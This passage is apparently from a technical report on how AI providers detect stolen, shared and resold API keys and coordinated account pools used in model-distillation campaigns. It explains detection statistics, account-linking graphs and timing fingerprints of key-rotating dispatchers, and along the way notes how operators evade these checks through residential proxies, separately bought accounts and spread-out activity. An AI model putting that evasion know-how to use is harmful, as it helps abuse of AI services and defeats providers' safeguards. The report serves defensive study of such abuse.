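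These signs can appear before the thief runs up a bill, but honest developers produce some of them too. Brucato's alert rule fires whenever Bedrock rejects a model request as invalid, so a bug in a customer's code can also trigger it. A narrower rule from another security company, Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key*, fires when a long-term key lists the available models and then calls one within 15 minutes. Most legitimate Bedrock workloads use short-lived credentials, so this pattern is unusual there. It would be a weaker sign on a model developer's own API, where customers normally use long-term keys.

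In another case, Sysdig found that an intruder took working credentials from public storage buckets and moved through 19 identities in the victim's Amazon account. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing AI Workloads in AWS* dates the incident to November 2025 and reports that the intruder went from leaked credentials to full control in eight minutes. After checking that logging was off, the intruder called nine models from five developers, including an image generator and an embedding model, according to TechNadu's *AI-Assisted Cloud Intrusion Compromises AWS Environment in 8 Minutes*. A customer whose application has used one model for months has little reason to start calling so many. Amazon could see the calls to all nine models, but each developer could at best have seen the calls to its own.

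Spending can also jump. Brucato calculated a worst case of over $46,000 a day for the victim, assuming 500,000 tokens a minute in each of four regions, day and night, at an average of $0.016 per thousand tokens. At that rate, a thief would exceed the normal daily spending of a $200-a-day customer in just over six minutes. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* later estimated that a newer model such as Claude 3 Opus could cost the victim two to three times as much.

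Not every thief spends like this. The same Sysdig report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, lists motives that range from free personal use to selling access to banned users. Personal use may barely change a busy company's bill. A thief who wants the key to keep working also has reason to keep spending low.

Nobody appears to have published detection and false-alarm rates for stolen model keys. Incident reports can't supply them, because they describe only accounts that thieves used. Research on account takeover at large websites relies on login records. For example, *Forecasting Suspicious Account Activity at Large-Scale Online Service Providers* (2018) summarises each account by 13 features, such as the number of login attempts and login types. A provider could collect similar features for subscription accounts, but software that uses an API key never logs in.

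A closer match comes from online games, where a stronger player may take over an account to raise its rank. In *You Are Not My Teammate*, Lee and Kim (2026) compared each League of Legends account with its own past, without labelled cases of misuse. They described playing style with 12 features, including choice of characters and share of the team's damage, and adjusted several of them for the player's position in the team. An account's score is the distance between its last 5 matches and the 20 before them. They set the threshold where the distribution of scores starts to thin out.

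The method flagged 15 of 100 ordinary accounts, and nobody knows how many of those had changed hands. It also flagged 8 of 10 accounts whose owners had been told to play differently. Those owners may not resemble a new player, so this result is weak evidence of how well the method detects real takeovers. If misuse was already under way during the 20 baseline matches, the method treats it as normal, as Lee and Kim acknowledge.

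A provider that copied this method would need an equivalent of its adjustment for position. Without one, a developer who moved from writing code to writing documentation would look like a different person, because their prompt length, model and working pattern would all change in one afternoon.

### Shared logins

There appears to be no published test of a detector for shared accounts on an AI service. The nearest large test concerns web searches on shared home computers. *From Devices to People* (White, Hassan and colleagues, 2014) used records from about 1.75 million American computers on which people had to indicate who was searching. More than one person used 56.5% of the computers.

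The team trained a classifier on these labels, so an unsupervised method would probably do worse. The classifier's AUC was 0.94 with about 70 features and 0.90 with time-of-day features alone. The most useful feature was the number of different four-hour periods in which a machine was active. Query volume was much less useful, since shared machines sent only about 20% more queries per day than single-user ones.

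The classifier wrongly labelled about 18% of single-user machines as shared. That is tolerable when more than half of all machines are shared. If only 1% of a provider's accounts were shared, the same error rates would mean that only about 5% of the accounts it flagged were actually shared.

Counting the users was harder than detecting that there was more than one. White and colleagues' estimate was off by 0.64 people on average, compared with 1.48 when they guessed from the overall distribution. The strongest feature was the share of searches on children's topics, which indicates a family but would be of little use for five developers who share a subscription.

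#### Estimating the number of users without labels

A mixture model treats an account's sessions as draws from several sources, each with its own habits. If there are k users, the probability of seeing a session x is

p(x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + … + wₖpₖ(x),

where pᵢ describes the habits of user i and wᵢ is that user's share of the sessions. The features could be the hour, the client software and an embedding of the prompts. An algorithm called expectation maximisation starts from a rough guess at the users' habits, works out which user most probably produced each session, re-estimates the habits from those assignments, and repeats until little changes.

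Adding users always improves the fit, so the analyst needs a penalty for extra users. The usual one is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = q × ln(m) − 2 × ln(L).

Here q is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, m is the number of sessions, and L is the probability of the data under the fitted model. The model with the lowest BIC is preferred. Suppose an account has 500 sessions, each described by two features, and each user's sessions follow a normal distribution.

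| Users assumed | Quantities estimated (q) | ln(L) | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −2,140 | 4,311 |
| 2 | 11 | −2,080 | 4,228 |
| 3 | 17 | −2,070 | 4,246 |

The BIC is lowest with two clusters. Two patterns of use don't show that two people are using the key, because one person who codes at work and plans meals at home would produce both.

Zhang, Fawaz and colleagues (2014) applied this approach to film ratings in *Guess Who Rated This Movie*. They assumed that each person's ratings follow a formula based on the films' features, and assigned each rating to the person whose formula predicted it best. The AUC for telling merged accounts from single ones was 0.77 when they merged the ratings of real two-person households, and 0.98 when they merged those of random pairs of Netflix users. The random pairs were easier to separate, partly because they came from accounts that the method had already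 classed as single, and partly because real couples tend to have more in common than strangers.

The number of accounts classed as shared also depends heavily on the threshold. Among 54,390 Netflix accounts, the method classed 17,558 as shared using BIC and 4,072 using a stricter rule that kept only extreme cases. Nobody could check either figure because there was no record of who used the accounts.

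#### Recognising people by their prompts

Two studies of real AI conversations test a related problem: whether a provider can tell who wrote a prompt. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) mixed conversations from many people, removed the names and used clustering algorithms to group the conversations by author. They scored the groups with BCubed F, which is 1 when every group contains all of one author's conversations and nobody else's. The algorithms scored 0.4 to 0.6, against 0.1 to 0.3 for random grouping.

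Pham and colleagues also tried to match anonymous conversations to users whose earlier conversations the provider knew. They set the threshold so that 10% of unknown users had at least one conversation wrongly matched. At that threshold they recognised 50 to 75% of coding-agent users, of whom there were only about 30, and at most about 10% of ordinary chat users. Coding conversations may be easier to match because developers return to the same project for weeks. If so, the clusters in a shared coding account could correspond to projects rather than people.

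Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026), in *PromptPrint*, collected 20 prompts from each of 1,034 ChatGPT users. Given a new prompt by one of these users, their best system named the right author 64% of the time. A provider investigating an account instead needs to know whether its owner or an outsider wrote a prompt. When they tested whether a prompt came from anyone in the known group, the equal error rate, at which the system accepts outsiders as often as it rejects genuine users, was 38 to 42%. Guessing gives 50%. They scored each outsider by the closest match among all the known users, so a check against one owner might do better. People's style was distinctive on average but shifted with the task, so one person can look like several.

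#### Two overlapping sessions a day

Overlapping sessions look like a more direct sign, because one person can't type in two places at once. Suppose that Ana has four half-hour sessions a day on her laptop and three ten-minute sessions on her phone, at random times within 16 waking hours. A phone session overlaps a laptop session if it starts during the laptop session or in the ten minutes before it, which is a window of 40 minutes. The expected number of overlaps is

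4 × 3 × 40 / 960 = 0.5 a day.

The log shows two overlaps in one day. If overlaps are independent and so follow a Poisson distribution, Ana alone would produce two or more on about 9% of days. One such day is therefore weak evidence that someone else is using her key. Two a day for two weeks would make 28 overlaps, when Ana alone would produce about 7 on average.

If Ben also uses the account, with the same devices and habits as Ana, the expected number of overlaps rises to about 3.2 a day, because his sessions can also overlap hers. A total of 28 overlaps in a fortnight is about 1.5 million times as likely if both of them use the account as if only Ana does.

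Now suppose that Ana lives alone and runs a coding agent on her laptop for two three-hour stretches a day. With the same three phone sessions, she produces about 1.2 overlaps a day. The fortnight's total of 28 is then about 1.4 times as likely if Ana uses the account alone with her agent as it is if she shares it with Ben and neither runs an agent. The provider's conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on which kind of single user it compares the account with. Ana's use of the two devices isn't independent either, since she may pick up her phone because the laptop is busy, and this raises the number of innocent overlaps further.

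Distance can help. Requests typed in Berlin and São Paulo within 20 minutes can't come from the same pair of hands, but Ana may be in Berlin while her agent runs on a rented server in Brazil, or she may have switched on a VPN. Other honest arrangements have their own resemblances to a shared login:

| Arrangement | How it resembles a shared login | What may tell it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Family on one subscription | Different subjects, reading levels and hours | Mostly one home address |
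| Team using a company key | Overlapping sessions, many devices | A business contract, related work |
| One person with several devices | Overlapping sessions, several clients and networks | Subjects carry over from one device to another |
| Automated agent | Long overlaps, night-time activity | Repeated prompt structure, steady client software |

A family's use may still break the terms, but a provider can't decide from the statistics whether to cut off a parent and a teenager, because that is a commercial decision.

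### Resold keys

Dozens of users on one personal subscription would be enough to raise suspicion, but dozens on one API key are normal. A company that builds a travel assistant, for example, sends every traveller's question under its own key. A provider looking for resale therefore has to check whether the users are all using the same product. The travel assistant's requests tend to carry the same instructions and concern the same subject, whereas relay customers bring their own tools, instructions, languages and tasks.

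A normalised entropy can measure how flat an account's daily rhythm is. White and colleagues divided the day into six four-hour periods and computed

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₆ ln p₆) / ln 6,

where pᵢ is the share of activity in period i. H is 0 if everything happens in one period and 1 if activity is spread evenly. A developer who sends 10% of requests in the early morning, 40% around midday, 35% in the afternoon and 15% in the evening scores 0.70. An account with between 14 and 20% in every period scores above 0.99.

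In White and colleagues' data, entropy rose with the number of people using a machine. It would also rise for a relay whose customers were spread across time zones. If all the customers lived in China, the relay would show an ordinary daily pattern in Chinese time, which would be suspicious only if the account claimed to be somewhere else, such as Ohio. A monitoring program that runs every ten minutes for one honest company also has an entropy score close to 1.

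The same formula works for languages and subjects, and language can be a strong clue. Pham and colleagues left non-English coding conversations out of their tests because they were so rare that the language alone would identify the author. A translation service or a global help desk has legitimate reasons to use many languages, so a mix of languages is most informative when the tasks are also unrelated.

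Gateway software can leave traces that don't depend on what customers ask. Hou and colleagues examined 1,588 routes in projects that repackage free access, and 794 of them rebuild the prompt or the conversation history before sending it on. On 210 routes, the software turns ordinary text answers into structured tool calls, because the original product doesn't offer them. A provider may then see a long conversation arrive as a single message, or a chat product receive instructions about output formats that no human reader would want. Hou and colleagues also cite Chipotlai Max, a project that used the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer-support chatbot to answer requests from coding tools. Code in the logs of a restaurant's support chatbot is a much clearer anomaly than code on a general-purpose account.

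When a program opens an encrypted connection, the options it offers are typical of the software library it uses, and fingerprints called JA3 and JA4 condense those options into a short code. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) treats these fingerprints as a way to characterise the client library. Network traffic alone doesn't identify the user. If a request is labelled as coming from a well-known coding tool but its fingerprint belongs to a library the tool doesn't use, something probably sits between the tool and the API, which may be a relay or a company's security gateway.

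Relays also tend to forward requests as their customers send them, without waiting for earlier answers to finish. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) calls this pattern an open loop, unlike that of a worker who waits for each answer before sending the next request. A popular legitimate app also runs in an open loop.

Network addresses are of limited help in detecting a shared, stolen or resold key. Okta's researchers told The Hacker News that bot operators use residential proxies, which send traffic through ordinary household connections with little or no history of abuse. Blocking such an address could also cut off the household.

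All of these measures need enough requests from one account. Poison Claude, the small reseller that Okta found, assigns each customer request to one of the accounts in its pool, so any one account may show only part of each customer's activity. Moonshot's accounts would have averaged fewer than six relayed requests a day. At that rate, one account's log might contain a Python error, a cover letter and a question about tax, which could easily have all come from one person.

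## How are accounts run by one operator linked?

An analyst can learn little from an account that sends six requests a day. But its operator may run thousands of others, and they all need payment cards, email addresses, servers and software. Operators reuse some of these because a fresh set for every account costs money, so a provider can look for accounts that share them.

Analysts link accounts by building a graph in which each account is a node and an edge joins any two accounts that share something, such as a payment card, network address, device, sign-up phone number or unusual version of the client software. A set of accounts with many edges between them may be a pool run by one operator.

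### How much a shared detail should count

Most details that accounts share do not mean that one operator runs them. In *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) found that most network addresses in one day's Facebook logins had fewer than 100 users, while a few had more than 100,000. Sharing one of those few addresses is almost no evidence that two accounts are linked.

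A simple weight for an attribute that n of a provider's N accounts share is

w = ln(N / n).

If an operator used the same card for all its accounts, any two of them would share it with probability 1, while an unrelated account would have it with probability n/N. The weight is the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, log(N/n), so an analyst can add the weights of independent attributes.

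Suppose a provider has a million accounts and is looking at six of them, A to F.

| Shared attribute | Which of the six have it | Accounts with it in total | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | A, B, C | 3 | 12.7 |
| Address of a rented server | B, C, D | 40 | 10.1 |
| University network | D, E | 20,000 | 3.9 |
| Card prefix (the digits that identify the bank) | D, E, F | 50,000 | 3.0 |

Without weights, all six accounts form one chain. With weights, B and C score 22.8 because they share both the card and the server, while D and E score only 6.9 from the network and the prefix. Even 6.9 is too high because the two attributes aren't independent, since students at one university often use the same bank. A threshold of 10 keeps A, B, C and D together and drops E and F.

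D is the doubtful case. If the server belongs to a relay, D is probably one of the relay's accounts, but if it belongs to a small VPN company, D may be a student using the VPN for privacy. The formula gives both cases the same weight, so someone has to find out which kind of company the server belongs to.

Common attributes also make the graph very large. Joining every pair of the 20,000 accounts on the university network would take about 200 million edges. Analysts can avoid this by making the network a node of its own, with one edge to each account, or by ignoring very common attributes.

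### From edges to groups

The simplest way to extract groups is to take connected components, where two accounts belong to the same group if a chain of edges links them. Cao and colleagues chose this method for Facebook because it runs quickly on very large graphs.

Grouping accounts by connected components can fail because one bad edge can join two unrelated groups. Suppose a relay runs 300 accounts, and a freelance web developer has set up accounts for 80 small businesses on her own card. The relay's owner once hired her, and she logged in to one of his accounts from her laptop. That login puts all 380 accounts in one component, and a provider that bans the component cuts off 80 honest businesses.

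Such accidents become more serious as the graph grows. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed in 1960 that when edges fall at random, a giant component forms once nodes average more than one edge each. With a million accounts, falsely linking one pair in a million is enough to reach that threshold. At an average of two false edges per account, about 80% of accounts would be in one component. Real false edges are not random, so the figures will differ, but a rule for linking pairs that looks very accurate can still produce useless groups.

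*Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* describes a case of this on real traffic. Its graph linked two keys when a request on one often came within a second after an answer ended on the other. Some busy platform accounts finished a request every few milliseconds, so the graph linked them to unrelated keys. The graph merged real accounts with the simulated pools in the test, and for most of those pools it recovered at most a quarter of the keys.

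Community detection is less sensitive to a single bad edge. The best-known version divides the graph so as to maximise a quantity called modularity:

Q = Σ [ Lg / L − (Kg / 2L)² ].

The sum runs over the groups. L is the number of edges in the whole graph, Lg is the number inside group g, and Kg is the total number of edge ends at the group's members. The second term is the share of edges the group would be expected to contain by chance. For two sets of five accounts, with every pair inside a set linked and one edge between the sets, Q is 0.45 if they count as two groups and 0 if they count as one, so the method separates them.

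Maximizing modularity can merge small groups in large graphs, as Santo Fortunato and Marc Barthélemy showed in 2007. In a graph of ten million edges, merging two fully linked pools of 50 accounts with a single edge between them raises Q. If one pool is a company's legitimate set of accounts, the method wrongly groups it with the other, as connected components would.

### Searching for the densest group

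A third approach looks for one unusually dense set of nodes and leaves the rest of the graph alone. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, score a set S as

g(S) = (suspicion of the nodes in S + suspicion of the edges inside S) / number of nodes in S.

Hooi and colleagues' algorithm starts with every node, removes the one that contributes least to the score, recalculates, and repeats until nothing is left. It then returns the highest-scoring set found along the way. They prove that this set's score is at least half of the highest possible score.

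With the edge weights above and no prior suspicion of any account, the six accounts give these scores.

| Accounts left | Total edge weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E, F | 81.4 | 13.6 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 75.4 | 15.1 |
| A, B, C, D | 68.5 | 17.1 |
| A, B, C | 48.3 | 16.1 |
| B, C | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The algorithm returns A, B, C and D without anyone choosing a threshold, but whether D belongs in the group depends on who owns the server.

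Hooi and colleagues built their method for graphs that link users to the things they review or follow. *No Place to Hide* (2018) applies the same kind of score to a graph of accounts that share information, which is closer to a provider's problem.

The score also resists camouflage, where fraudsters add links to honest targets to look normal, because it counts only links inside the set. For example, if a relay's accounts share a payment card, logging in from a busy café as well doesn't lower their score.

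On a Twitter graph of 1.47 billion edges, a Carnegie Mellon algorithm picked out 4,031 accounts that followed 4,313 others, with 68% of the possible links between the two groups present. *Carnegie Mellon Algorithm Uncovers Online Social Site Fraudsters* (Schaffhauser, 2016) reports that the researchers labelled 57% of the followers and 40% of the followed accounts as fraudulent, compared with 12% and 25% in control groups. The accounts were worth investigating, but banning them all would have hit many that nobody had shown to be fraudulent.

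Later systems have mostly made this search faster. *Spade* (2022) updates the result as the graph changes, and *Dupin* (2025) spreads the work over many processors. Both still offer Hooi and colleagues' score as an option.

### Accounts that act together

Accounts with no card or address in common may still be linked by doing the same things at the same times. Security researchers first used this approach against botnets, groups of infected computers that take orders from one controller. In *BotMiner* (2008), Gu, Perdisci and colleagues clustered the machines on a network twice, once by how they communicated (for example, connections per hour and bytes per second) and once by suspicious activity such as scanning or sending spam. They flagged machines that were grouped together both times. Many honest programs communicate in regular patterns, and many machines occasionally do something odd,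 but few machines do both as a group.

The researchers added recordings of eight botnets, one at a time, to real traffic from a university campus, and the method found all eight. The test was fairly easy, though, because they had generated five of the recordings themselves in a controlled network, and for the other three they assumed that a monitor would detect the malicious activity.

*CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) detects fake "likes" on Facebook pages by looking for at least n users who liked the same m pages, with all their likes for any one page falling inside a short window. A looser version lets each user miss a few pages. Every page has its own window, so an operator can't avoid detection by filling its orders one page a month. With illustrative limits of 20 users, 5 pages and one week, an operator with 1,000 accounts could use all of them on the first four pages, but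 could then add only about three likes a day to each further page without being caught.

CopyCatch works when a user can do each thing only once. Cao and colleagues' system, SynchroTrap, handles repeated actions such as logins and photo uploads. Two actions match if they involve the same object (an address or a target page, for instance) and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. The similarity of two accounts over a week is

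matched actions / (actions of the first + actions of the second − matched actions).

If two accounts take 20 actions each and 15 match, they have 25 distinct actions between them and score 15/25 = 0.6. SynchroTrap links pairs of accounts that score above a threshold, takes the connected components, and discards any with fewer than 200 accounts.

| System | Data | What it found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
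| BotMiner | Ten days of campus traffic; eight botnets added to one of the days | 372 of 374 infected machines | Wrongly flagged 0 to 1% of machines per day |
| CopyCatch | Up to 10.4 billion Facebook likes | Total not published | All 22 sampled groups used deceitful likes |
| SynchroTrap | One month of activity in five Facebook and Instagram functions | 1,156 campaigns with over 2 million accounts | Over 99% of sampled accounts were malicious |

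The Facebook figures measure precision on live traffic, which is the harder thing to get right at that scale, but not how much abuse got through. Finding no errors in a sample of 22 groups is also compatible with an error rate of up to about 13%. SynchroTrap's result is stronger, and Facebook's other detectors had not found at least 70% of the accounts it caught in each function. Part of its precision comes from the 200-account minimum, which Zhipu's 273 accounts would have met but a relay with 50 accounts would not.

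Operators of like farms have since escaped this kind of detection by spreading their likes over longer periods and also liking popular pages. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) argues that Fraudar is also less effective when fraudsters' actions are less synchronized.

*A Synchronized Action Framework for Responsible Detection of Coordination on Social Media* (2021) uses a small time window to limit chance matches between ordinary users. It also counts combined actions, such as tweeting a particular hashtag and link together, which two strangers are less likely to do at the same time.

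Chance matches are a much bigger problem on a model API. If two unrelated accounts each send 100 requests a day at random times, each request on the first account has an average of about eight requests on the second within an hour before or after it, but only 0.02 within ten seconds. A short window therefore reduces chance matches, but the shared object must also be specific, because thousands of customers call the same model in any ten seconds. A long, unusual instruction text that two accounts send within the same minute would be better evidence, unless a popular coding tool sends that text for all its users.

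Accounts in a pool may not even be busy at the same moments, since a dispatcher often makes its keys take turns.

### What linked the campaigns Anthropic reported

Anthropic's February 2026 report describes DeepSeek's campaign as the most visibly coordinated of the three it covers. The accounts had identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which Anthropic read as an attempt to balance the load between them. These three kinds of evidence are fairly separate. A shared payment method could come from a company that pays for several teams, and coordinated timing from a popular scheduling tool. An innocent explanation for both is much harder to find when the accounts also send the same kind of requests, many of them asking Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer. BotMiner applies the same reasoning to computers instead of accounts.

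Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types that reached Claude by several routes, and Anthropic says this variety made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation. To link accounts in a graph, the provider needs a field that they all have. If one account pays by card through the website and another is a customer of a cloud platform, the provider may have no common payment record. Anthropic had to rely on request metadata instead, as it also did for MiniMax.

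When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which a synchrony detector might also catch. Honest customers switch quickly to new models too, so the timing would be stronger evidence of a link among accounts that already had something else in common.

Anthropic says it has built tools for identifying coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts, but doesn't explain how they work. The report doesn't name the metadata fields it compared or explain how it discounts attributes that many customers share. It gives no rate of false links and doesn't say how many of the roughly 24,000 accounts each signal would have found alone. It is also unclear whether Anthropic discovered the campaigns through links between accounts, or noticed suspicious prompts first and then used links to find the remaining accounts. Publishing the details would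 help operators avoid the checks, but without them outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic's success depended on operators being careless.

### Why providers start with links, and where they fail

Links are a sensible first check because the provider already collects most of the data for billing and security. It can compare a new account's card and device with those of banned accounts before the account has sent a prompt, and without reading anybody's conversations. An analyst can also find more accounts through seed expansion, which starts from a few accounts already identified and ranks all the others by how closely they are tied to those few. Cao and colleagues similarly suggest using the addresses, browser cookies and target pages shared by a SynchroTrap group as signatures for faster detectors.

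The method depends on operators reusing details across accounts, and the relay market sells ways to avoid this. An operator who buys cards and accounts from several merchants may hold a pool of accounts with no detail in common. Conversely, a merchant that registers accounts in bulk may leave the same traces on all of them and then sell them to twenty different relays. The graph then shows one large group that corresponds to the merchant, and a provider that treats it as a single distillation campaign misidentifies who is behind the requests.

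Stolen accounts are even harder to link, because the details on file are real and belong to the victims. Among the malicious accounts that installed rogue apps in the Facebook campaigns, attackers had taken over 43% with malware and 21% by tricking the owners. Similarly, forty stolen API keys may belong to forty honest, unrelated companies.

When customers use a model through a cloud platform, the model's developer loses much of the payment record, as the Moonshot case suggests. Cloud platforms can also make unrelated accounts look linked, for example when a legitimate reseller sends all its customers' requests from the same servers, so that they all come from one address.

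Shared IP addresses are generally weak evidence that accounts are linked. The two million accounts that SynchroTrap caught used about 1.2 million addresses, many belonging to large internet providers and some to Amazon's cloud. An API provider that gives shared addresses a low weight will miss a pool of accounts that share nothing else, but a high weight will link unrelated customers of the same mobile network.

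When an operator has bought or stolen every key separately and hidden its own addresses, the keys may share only the client software that decides when each one sends a request.

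## What does the timing of requests reveal about a pool of accounts?

How a dispatcher chooses a key for each request can leave a pattern in the provider's log. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, a November 2026 preprint, tests how much a provider can learn from when each request arrived and when its answer ended. The method needs no prompts, payment records or network addresses.

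Snigdha Chandan Khilar, an independent researcher, is the sole author and also wrote the study of simulated campaigns in chat logs described earlier. He built the campaigns, the detectors and much of the test traffic himself, so other people need to confirm the results. But he published his code and logs, and 52 of the 68 predictions he wrote down before running the experiments that tested them held.

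### Workers and dispatchers

The client software behind a pool usually runs several workers at once. A closed-loop worker sends each new request when the previous answer is complete, as most data-collection scripts do. An open loop sends requests without waiting for answers. Khilar treats a relay as an open loop because its customers' requests arrive independently of one another. Real relays are probably a mixture, since a customer's coding agent also waits for each answer.

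| Dispatcher | How it picks a key | Pattern in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Round-robin counter | All workers take the next key from one list | A wave of activity along the list; nearly equal request counts |
| One counter per worker | Each worker goes through the list on its own | Each key has one usual successor |
| Shuffle | Draws a random key for every request | Keys take turns, in no fixed order |
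| Sticky | Keeps a key for a while, then moves on | Keys take turns, but only over longer periods |
| Rotation on refusal | Uses a key until the provider refuses it for exceeding its quota | Another key starts right after a refusal |
| Pinned | Gives each worker its own key | None that differs from honest batch jobs |

### The occupancy ratio

A request is in flight from the moment it arrives until its answer ends. Khilar calls the number of requests a key has in flight its occupancy. For a pool of M keys, the occupancy ratio is

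R = Var(N) / (Var(X₁) + Var(X₂) + … + Var(X_M)),

where Xᵢ is the occupancy of key i, N is the total for the pool, and Var is the variance over time.

If the keys belong to unrelated users, R is 1, because the variance of a sum of independent quantities equals the sum of their variances. Closed-loop workers that share keys make R smaller because they keep the total across the keys fairly steady. The total can never exceed the number of workers, and a worker that finishes on one key soon starts on another.

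Suppose 8 workers share 40 keys, each worker independently has a request in flight 80% of the time, and every request goes to a random key. The variance of the total number of requests in flight is 8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.28. Each key averages 0.16 requests in flight, with a variance of about 0.157, so the variances of the 40 keys sum to 6.27. R, the ratio of the total's variance to this sum, is 1.28 / 6.27, or about 0.2.

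For workers that are busy a share p of the time, the general formula is

R = (1 − p) / (1 − p/M).

The number of workers cancels out, so R mainly measures how busy they are. If they were busy 20% of the time instead of 80%, R would be 0.8, which is much harder to tell from 1.

R rises above 1 when keys are busy at the same moments, and would reach 16 for sixteen keys in perfect step. Honest users also tend to be busy at the same hours, so Khilar cuts time into short blocks, such as 20 seconds, and subtracts each block's average before computing the variances. Varying the block length shows how long the dispatcher holds a key. If it holds each key for a minute, the keys look independent in blocks of a few seconds and take turns in blocks of several minutes.

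When a busy server slows down, all the answers in flight take longer at once, so unrelated keys appear to be busy at the same time and the ratio R rises. On an overloaded test server, a relay that chose keys at random had an R of 1.36, and the classifier wrongly reported its keys as acting together. Recomputing R from request arrivals alone lowered it to 1.01. Because slowdowns raise R, they don't make honest users look as if they take turns, but they can hide some turn-taking.

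The timestamps also give an estimate of the number of workers. If a pool sends two requests a second, and each worker spends three seconds on an answer and then pauses for one second, 2 × (3 + 1) = 8 workers must be running. In two live runs, Khilar's estimate was within 0.4 of the true number for every pool whose workers were always busy, except one with long random waits.

### The wave behind a round-robin counter

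A round-robin counter goes through its list of keys in order and starts again at the end. Suppose it assigns a request to the next of 40 keys every half second, and every answer takes four seconds. Eight keys are busy at any moment, always next to each other on the list, and this block moves round the list every 20 seconds.

Each key is busy 20% of the time, so two unrelated keys with the same load would be busy together 4% of the time. Neighbours on the list start half a second apart and overlap for 3.5 of every 20 seconds, or 17.5% of the time. Their correlation is

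(0.175 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.84.

Keys at least eight places apart never overlap, and their correlation is −0.25.

The provider can recover the order of the list from the correlations between keys. It puts the correlations for all pairs into a table, leaves out each key's correlation with itself, and computes the table's eigenvectors, which describe the strongest patterns that many keys share. For a round-robin pool, the two strongest patterns together give each key a position on a circle. The keys appear around the circle in the same order as in the client's list, so an investigator could guess which key the campaign will use after a ban.

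The largest eigenvalue, θ, measures the strength of this pattern, which Khilar calls a ring. In the example above, θ would be about 7.8, and uneven answer times would lower it. Khilar's general formula for the correlations has no adjustable constants and uses only the pool's answer times and delays. For three live pools, it predicted θ values of 6.83, 4.58 and 2.73, and he measured 6.91, 4.67 and 2.79.

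A round-robin relay also produces a ring, because it uses the keys in order whether or not the previous request has finished. Its R stays close to 1 or higher, so the occupancy ratio alone would not detect it.

Request counts give separate evidence of a counter. If a counter assigns 8,000 requests to 40 keys in turn, each key gets 200. Random choice would give the same average, with a standard deviation of about 14. To test whether counts are too even, Khilar adds up (count − average)² / average over all the keys. The sum is roughly the number of keys minus one for random choice and almost zero for a counter.

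This test doesn't use the arrival times of the requests. The ring test does, and it doesn't depend on the counts being equal. It compares the pool with copies in which Khilar shifted each key's timeline by a random amount, which breaks any link in timing but leaves every count unchanged. The z-score is the number of standard deviations between the real pool and the average copy, and the classifier reports a ring when z exceeds 6.

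Equal counts alone don't prove there is a counter, because an evaluation program that runs the same set of questions on several accounts also produces them.

### Tests on live servers

Khilar ran a small language model on a single graphics processor, behind a gateway that logged every request. Separate programs acted as the honest users and the pools. He had set the classifier's thresholds beforehand in simulation. With short answers and a lightly loaded server, the classifier correctly labelled all 12 groups of keys, including honest users, for whom the right label is "none". On the overloaded server it labelled 11 of 12 correctly and mislabelled the random relay.

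The hardest live test used 742 keys, two copies of the model and a quota of 15 requests a minute per key. It included five dispatchers that Khilar had not used when he set the thresholds:

- two kinds of rotation on refusal, one with a shared position in the list and one with a position for each worker;
- a hash, which picks the key from the task's identifier;
- a sticky dispatcher that changes keys after 60 seconds;
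- hedging, which sends each request on two keys and keeps the faster answer.

The classifier flagged all five in both 40-minute phases. Khilar had correctly predicted the labels for the hash and the sticky dispatcher. The classifier mislabelled rotation on refusal with a shared position as one counter per worker. The mistake is understandable because all the workers use one key until the provider refuses it, then move together to the next, so each key has a fixed successor. This pool also had the lowest R in any of the tests, 0.014 in one phase and 0.013 in the other.

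Random groups of 40 simulated users had an average R of 1.00 in both phases, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so spreading requests over two copies of the model did not create false turn-taking. After a refusal, the pools that switch keys also started requests on another key within 0.3 seconds far more often than expected by chance. A provider can look for this without knowing which dispatcher a pool uses, because the provider issued the refusals.

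Khilar also searched all 742 keys without starting from any suspects, which he calls blind discovery. The search found all 40 keys in the round-robin pool in both phases and flagged no simulated users. The previous version had found none of the 40 because its filter for keys that one worker holds for a long time, which add noise, also discarded keys from the pool.

### Three hours of real traffic

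Testing timing methods on real traffic requires logs that record when each request arrives and when its answer ends, and providers rarely release them. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) published such a log in *A Year in LLM Serving*, using data from Chutes, a platform that serves mostly open models. It covers 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 anonymised users between April 2025 and April 2026, but does not include the prompts.

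Nobody has labelled the abuse in this log, but the log probably contains some pools of accounts. Nixon and colleagues show that many users took up one popular model at the same moments. They suggest that some customers may have split their traffic across several accounts to stay under the platform's limits, and that proxies may be among the heaviest users.

Khilar took three one-hour windows from the log. He used one for development and opened the other two only after he had finalized his code. The windows had 3,014, 1,611 and 3,069 accounts with at least 10 requests. He added the same eleven simulated pools to each window, drawing answer times from that hour's real requests. In every window, the classifier gave ten of the pools the label they had received on the live servers, but it labelled the sticky dispatcher a shuffle. He also tested random groups of real accounts, 200 of light users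 and 200 of heavier users per window. The classifier labelled 199 or 200 of the light groups and 192 to 199 of the heavier groups "none".

This test is closer to a provider's conditions than the live servers were, but the campaigns were still simulated, so their requests could not slow down the real ones or wait behind them in a queue.

#### The groups nobody planted

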